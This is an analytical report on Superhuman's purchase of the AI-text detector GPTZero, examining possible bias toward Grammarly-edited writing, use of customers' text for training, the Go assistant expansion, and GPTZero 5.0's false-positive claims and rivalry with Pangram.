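GPTZero's Polished label, for human writing that an LLM has edited, covers much of what Grammarly sells. GPTZero has categorized it as both AI and Mixed. When GPTZero introduced the label, Napier named Grammarly as an example of the help it should indicate, and said the work was still original. GPTZero expected to apply the label to 4.4% of the documents users submit.

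GPTZero chose this relatively mild label before the deal to reduce false accusations. Even milder verdicts on edited text after the deal wouldn't prove that Superhuman interfered.

Superhuman could change the verdicts without announcing a new policy. GPTZero trains its detector to recognize Polished writing using edited texts whose similarity to the original falls between two unpublished thresholds. Suppose the lower threshold is 0.6 and Grammarly rewrites an essay so heavily that its similarity is 0.55. Reducing that threshold to 0.5 would add such texts to the Polished examples, and the detector would learn to label similar essays Polished instead of AI. Reducing the upper threshold would remove the most lightly edited texts from the examples, so the detector would probably label more of them human. Superhuman could also leave the detector unchanged and show Polished under Human.

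Superhuman gave a definition that would support such a change when it announced the deal, saying the question to ask about a text is whether the thinking, the argument and the original voice belong to a person. Many teachers would agree, but a detector examines the wording and can't tell who had the ideas. By this definition, an essay that Grammarly had entirely reworded might be authentic, while one that a student wrote from a chatbot's outline might not be.

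Even a small change to the detector could affect students. One school district with about 4,400 students pays GPTZero about $5,600 a year for licenses for 27 teachers, according to Michigan Public's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025). A teacher named Grady runs every essay through the detector. If the likelihood of AI is above 50%, he checks how long the student spent writing and how much they revised, and may then talk to them. If an update lowered the score for certain essays from 55% to 45%, he would no longer investigate them, and he would not be told that the update was the reason.

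Outsiders could detect such a change by running the same texts through every new version. They would need human writing that GPTZero is unlikely to have trained on. For Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*, reporters obtained 500 application essays from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, through a public records request. Researchers could have Grammarly edit half of a similar collection and other tools edit the rest by about the same amount. These invented figures show what to look for:

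| Edited essays labeled AI or Mixed | Before the deal | After a general change | After a change favoring Grammarly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited with Grammarly | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Edited with other tools | 60% | 40% | 60% |

The comparison with other tools is essential because a fall in the first row alone could mean that GPTZero had become more lenient about all editing. With 500 essays in each row, chance could produce a gap of about six percentage points, so the test would reveal blatant favoritism but could miss a subtle kind.

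It also requires results from before the deal. The earlier study of peer reviews includes such results for LLM editing in general, but it tested Grammarly's corrections only with Pangram.

Another warning sign would be a change in what GPTZero publishes. Its staff have reviewed Grammarly's products and reported unflattering results for Grammarly's detector, but the acquisition gives them a reason to stop.

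### Customers' text

Superhuman argues that GPTZero will benefit from what Grammarly knows about human writing. In its blog post, Superhuman offers "data across 40 million daily active users", but in its press release it refers instead to "expertise" in how those users write. GPTZero expects "customer insights". These terms could refer to very different things. Statistics on how often people accept a suggestion reveal little about anyone, but training a detector on customers' emails and essays would use their private text for a purpose many of them never considered.

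When they announced the deal, neither company said whether they would train the detector on customers' writing, or whether the privacy terms of Grammarly and GPTZero allow it. Individual users would have to check each product's terms, and universities and businesses would also have to check their contracts. A student whose teacher submits an essay to GPTZero may have no say in whether it is used for training.

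GPTZero already studies some of the text it receives, including documents whose results users dispute. Adam and colleagues also used submissions to study how people edit, and found that they mostly delete words or replace them with synonyms. Neither practice shows that GPTZero trains on the submitted documents themselves.

According to Superhuman's *Humanizer*, the page for the tool in the company's agent store, Grammarly's software can see information in a user's apps and browser tabs to give personalized help. That access doesn't amount to permission to train a detector.

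Grammarly's data could be very useful for detection, though. GPTZero's Polished examples are artificial, whereas Grammarly handles real drafts before and after editing. Ordinary documents from Grammarly users would be less useful, because nobody knows which parts came from a chatbot. Authorship could supply some of that information by recording what someone typed and pasted, so the most valuable training data may also be the most intrusive to collect.

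### Whether other detectors are more independent

Turnitin and Pangram don't have Superhuman's particular reason to be lenient about Grammarly's edits. Turnitin sells mainly to schools, not writers, and has campus-wide contracts with 17,000 institutions with 71 million students, according to Sacra's *Bundling risks commoditizing GPTZero*. Pangram is best known for detection. It gives software developers separate figures for AI-generated, AI-assisted and human-written text, so a school using those figures can decide whether AI assistance matters.

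No company that sells detection is neutral, because each gains when customers believe that AI writing is everywhere and that its own detector is accurate. Superhuman also isn't the only detection company to offer a humanizer. GPTZero itself sold AI help before the deal, including a tutor whose limits teachers could set.

The detector's independence matters more for some decisions than for others. A publisher that uses GPTZero to choose which submissions to read more closely can test it on manuscripts of known origin and judge it by the results. But when a university is disciplining a student who says "I only used Grammarly," GPTZero's owner has a financial interest in the answer. The university should at least consult a detector from another company, and preferably the student's drafts too.

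### The case for common ownership

Writing records are the best argument in Superhuman's favor. If Stevens could have shown that she typed her paper and accepted only spelling and grammar corrections, the hearing might have gone differently. Grammarly's Authorship tool came out in September 2024, almost a year after she handed in the paper. Superhuman can now offer such a record alongside the detector's result, in software that many students already use. However, Superhuman also decides how the record describes Grammarly's own edits, so teachers would need to know which rewritten sentences count as the student's and which as AI.

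The claim that Grammarly's knowledge of human writing will improve GPTZero is plausible, but Superhuman has published no experiment comparing the detector with and without that knowledge.

Superhuman also has a reputation to lose. If researchers showed that GPTZero favored Grammarly's users, schools could cancel both products. This should deter obvious manipulation, but concern for its reputation did not stop the company from using writers' names without permission in Expert Review. Schools may also be slow to leave. Sacra argues that the convenience of getting a detector with software a school already has matters more than a modest difference in accuracy. If so, it could also matter more than doubts about who owns the detector.

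Common ownership could help GPTZero detect text from Superhuman's own Humanizer, an advantage that an independent detector can't easily match. Superhuman runs the tool, so in principle it could watermark the output, or keep a private record of it, and give GPTZero the means to recognize it. A watermark would be less intrusive than a record, though it might require help from the supplier of the underlying LLM. Either method would make it much harder to deceive a teacher with Superhuman's software, but the company would probably lose some customers. Superhuman did not promise to use either method when it announced the deal.

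## July to December 2026: what has happened since the agreement

Superhuman had almost certainly completed its purchase of GPTZero by the start of October 2026, about three months after the agreement, but the exact date is unclear. Superhuman's *Company News* generally lists the newest posts first. "GPTZero is Now Part of Superhuman" is listed between the acquisition of Fathom, a meeting note-taking service, which TechCrunch covered on 14 September, and the expansion of Superhuman Go on 19 November.

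On 2 October, Lichtenberg described Superhuman as GPTZero's new parent company. If Superhuman published the post as soon as it owned GPTZero, the purchase closed in the second half of September. However, the posts may not be in exact date order. A post introducing an email assistant also appears above the Fathom announcement, although Superhuman released that assistant in July.

Other clues are of little help. Superhuman's *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since 6 July, doesn't name GPTZero among the company's subsidiaries, but its list gives only examples. GPTZero's June announcement still had the headline "GPTZero plans to join Superhuman" on 2 December, probably because nobody had updated it.

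In its summary of the post, Superhuman promises instructors "more reliable signals" and students "a fairer read on their work". It says this is because GPTZero's detector now sits alongside Grammarly's authorship tools. The summary includes no test results, and it is unclear whether a teacher can see a detector's score and a writing record in one place.

### The founders' new job

By October GPTZero had more than 20 million registered users, up from 19 million in June. Lichtenberg put its annual recurring revenue at $30 million, the same as in June, so it isn't clear whether sales had grown. GPTZero's own user counts are inconsistent, since its *Keep what's human in the classroom* gives the total as "20M+" but includes a letter from Edward Tian that puts it at more than 8 million.

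Tian and Alex Cui's combined team is responsible for building GPTZero's technology into a product that tens of millions of writers use. Most people use Grammarly on their own work, so writers would see the detection results themselves, rather than only the teachers who paste students' essays into GPTZero.

The headline of Lichtenberg's article quotes the founders as not wanting to be "a policeman of the Internet". This fits Tian's statement in 2023 that he didn't want anyone to use GPTZero to punish students. But the founders can't control how customers use GPTZero's results, and Yale used them as evidence in a disciplinary case. AI Vision, which labels strangers' posts as a user scrolls past them, also looks a lot like policing, even if no one is punished.

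### The November expansion of Superhuman Go

Over the summer, Superhuman released a more capable version of its assistant, Go. Superhuman's *Go 1.0* describes agents that can watch a channel in the messaging app Slack and answer requests there. Anyone could chat with Go, but only paying customers could connect their work apps or create their own agents.

Superhuman announced a much larger expansion on 19 November, as reported that day in *Superhuman unveils personal AI assistant and expands Go across entire suite* (Dotson, 2026). Go would now work inside Superhuman Mail and Superhuman Docs, which was called Coda until July. *Superhuman всюди просуває свого помічника Go* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, describes an assistant that checks the user's calendar, monitors their email and drafts replies without being asked. In Docs, users can give agents background tasks or set them to start when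 a particular event occurs. Superhuman also added 20 agents from partner companies, including DeepL, a translation service, and Blackboard, which many schools use to run courses.

Go also learns how a user writes and imitates that style in emails and documents. Lichtenberg reports that Tian once showed his old teacher John McPhee an AI-generated imitation of a McPhee article, and McPhee called it terrible and nothing like his style. But in Epoch AI's test, GPTZero missed far more AI text when the LLMs had samples of an author's work to imitate. Superhuman's improvements to Go therefore probably make AI text harder for GPTZero to detect.

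It isn't clear that the expansion included GPTZero's checks. *Superhuman Expands Its Go AI Assistant Across the Whole Suite* (Faisal, 2026) lists GPTZero among the products getting Go, along with Docs, Grammarly, Fathom and Mail. That would let someone using GPTZero ask Go for help. But in June Superhuman promised to make GPTZero available in Go, which would let someone reading a report or an email have Go check it for AI writing or invented references.

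Superhuman's list of new features, *You move fast. So do we*, has 15 entries for Go, Docs and Mail between 29 July and 19 November, none of which mentions GPTZero or AI detection. But the list is incomplete, so a missing entry is only weak evidence that a feature doesn't exist. Its only entry for the day of the launch is a set of controls that let administrators decide who can create, share and use agents, and it leaves out the meeting notes that Superhuman launched at the same time.

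There is no obvious technical obstacle. GPTZero already offers its AI detector and Hallucination Check through MCP, a standard way of connecting outside tools to AI assistants.

Faisal also reports that Superhuman's systems make more than 100 billion calls to LLMs a week. He describes this as thousands of calls per user per day, but with 40 million daily users it comes to about 360. Superhuman is still clearly processing a huge amount of text in the places where GPTZero wants its checks to appear.

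### Fathom got there first

Superhuman bought Fathom nearly three months after it agreed to buy GPTZero, but Fathom was more prominent in the November launch. Colleagues can now take notes together during a meeting, and Go can use the outcome to draft a proposal, according to Сизов.

The likely reason is that Fathom supplies information Go can use when writing. An assistant can write a better follow-up email if it has a record of what people agreed in a meeting, just as it can when it has access to their inbox and documents. GPTZero's detector doesn't help Go write. It could warn a user that a draft sounds like AI, or check the references in a document, but only after the writing is done. Superhuman may still add these features. So far, its purchases of Coda, the email app and Fathom fit together more closely than any of them does with GPTZero.

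GPTZero has kept more of its identity than Coda, which lost its name within 19 months of being bought. This fits Mehrotra's "trampoline" approach, but it could also mean that Superhuman has barely begun to combine the products.

### The June promises

Five of the promises from June are specific enough to check, at least roughly:

| Promise | Situation by late November | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing users keep the same service | GPTZero still has its own name, website and products, and has released a new detector | Kept so far |
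| New teaching resources over the summer | GPTZero held four online lessons in August | At least partly kept |
| Updated connections to school systems | GPTZero offers schools help with setting these up, but it may have done so before | Unclear |
| AI detection in email | Superhuman's list of updates to Mail includes nothing of the kind | No sign of it |
| GPTZero available in Superhuman Go | Faisal reports only that Go is coming to GPTZero | Unclear |

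The first promise is the easiest to keep, since it mostly required Superhuman to leave GPTZero alone.

The August lessons lasted an hour each. In one, Alex Adam, the lead author of GPTZero's technical report, explained how the detector works. Tian took part in another, on upcoming classroom tools, and the other two featured education journalists and teachers. GPTZero says more than 1,000 people attended, about one for every 2,000 educators it claims as users, though others can still watch the recordings. It isn't clear whether GPTZero ever added the more practical material it had promised for its dashboard.

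GPTZero advertises "LMS rollout support" to institutions that buy its most expensive kind of plan. An LMS, or learning management system, is the software students use to receive and hand in work. Blackboard, one such system, has a new agent that connects it to Go, but this isn't evidence that its connection to GPTZero has improved.

AI detection in email was the main example GPTZero gave of what the deal would make possible, so its absence matters most. The two Mail updates Superhuman listed were the July assistant, which sorts messages and drafts replies, and a rebuilt mobile app. Some users may already have been able to check their email, because Superhuman said in June that AI Vision worked on the biggest email platforms, but GPTZero was presumably promising something that would reach people who had never installed its tools.

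Only the teaching material had a deadline, and five months is a short time to combine two companies' software, especially if the sale didn't close until September. Superhuman seems to be late with nothing except possibly the dashboard material, but the main benefits it described in June have yet to appear.

### What Superhuman may do with users' writing

Superhuman's *Privacy Policy* (2026) partly answers a question left open in June, whether GPTZero's detector could be trained on what Grammarly's customers write. Superhuman may use content from individual accounts to train its AI models unless users opt out in their settings. Companies in the Superhuman group may also access user information to develop and improve products.

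Together, these terms appear to allow Superhuman to train a detector on a Grammarly user's drafts if that user's settings permit training. There is no evidence that it has done so. A student who sees the setting as a way to get better grammar suggestions might not expect it to affect a program that checks other students' essays.

If a school or employer manages the account, Superhuman instead handles the text under its contract with that institution. The policy doesn't list GPTZero among the products it covers, and GPTZero has a separate privacy policy on its own website. GPTZero tells schools that it complies with FERPA, the US law on student records, and deletes personal data on request.

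### GPTZero 5.0 and a reward for finding its mistakes

GPTZero released version 5.0 of its detector in November and offered rewards for human-written text that the detector wrongly labels as AI. The first person to find a passage of at least 750 words from 2020 or earlier wins $1,000. GPTZero also pays $100 for each published example of at least 300 words. In both cases, the detector must rate the passage at least 75% AI, and the passage must be ordinary prose written for people to read.

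GPTZero claims a false-positive rate below one in 50,000 for version 5.0. At exactly that rate, someone testing random human-written passages of 750 words would have to test about 37 million words, on average, to find one mistake. But anyone who wants the prize will look for unusually formal or repetitive writing instead, so a successful claim wouldn't disprove the company's figure. If nobody wins, that will be weak evidence for it unless GPTZero also reveals how many texts people tried.

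The company gives teachers a more cautious figure of about one in 4,000 human texts. Both figures could be right if this one includes shorter texts, which are harder to classify. As evidence, GPTZero reports no false positives on 10,402 student essays from the PERSUADE 2.0 collection, including 914 by English learners. This result is impressive, but a detector that wrongly flagged one in 3,500 such essays would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on the full set. For the English learners alone, the corresponding rate is about one in 300. To support a rate below one in 50,000 with the same confidence, GPTZero would need to test about 150,000 essays without a mistake.

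The reward also excludes the errors that matter most for this acquisition. "Mixed" results don't count, and the $1,000 passage must be unmodified. A student who wrote an essay and then corrected it with Grammarly is most likely to run into trouble with a "mixed" result or an error on modified text.

A third prize could help fill the gap. GPTZero plans to pay $1,000 each month for the best research using its detector, and gives participants free access. By its count, researchers have used the detector in 255 papers, 74 of them from 2026. The offer is a good sign for anyone who feared that the company would become less open after the sale. Someone could use the free access to test whether GPTZero is less likely to flag text edited with Grammarly than text edited with other companies' tools, though GPTZero would decide whether such a study won the prize.

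### Pangram's place in the public argument

Pangram, GPTZero's strongest rival, has moved into some of the areas Superhuman wants to enter. By mid-September, Pangram's *AI Detector* advertised a connection to Gmail and listed the publishing platform Substack among its customers. Pangram appears to have offered an email detector first, though Superhuman has a far larger audience for one.

Pangram was also central to the autumn's best-known argument about AI writing. In October the writer Vauhini Vara alleged that an LLM had generated the story that won the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing. The story's author responded publicly. *Pangram is not an oracle* (Emily, 2026) uses the case to discuss what readers can infer about a single text from a detector's advertised accuracy. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) defends the detector and argues that passing off AI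 writing as one's own is fraud. Both pieces are about Pangram, although GPTZero is older and says it has more than 20 million users.

GPTZero has tried to benefit from the attention. It reports that version 5.0 beat its competitors, including Pangram's latest version, on nine of 11 benchmarks. It also cites a test from Whitcomb's post in which GPTZero was more accurate than Pangram on edited writing. If that result holds more widely, it would be useful to Superhuman, whose customers produce a lot of edited writing.

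Part of the argument was about whether detectors are biased against African writers. GPTZero points to a study in which a professor named Chakrabarty examined 187 books by authors from Africa and its diaspora. GPTZero rated every book 0% AI, and Pangram rated only one above 1%. These results are reassuring about both detectors, but a whole book gives a detector far more text to analyze than a short story or an email does.
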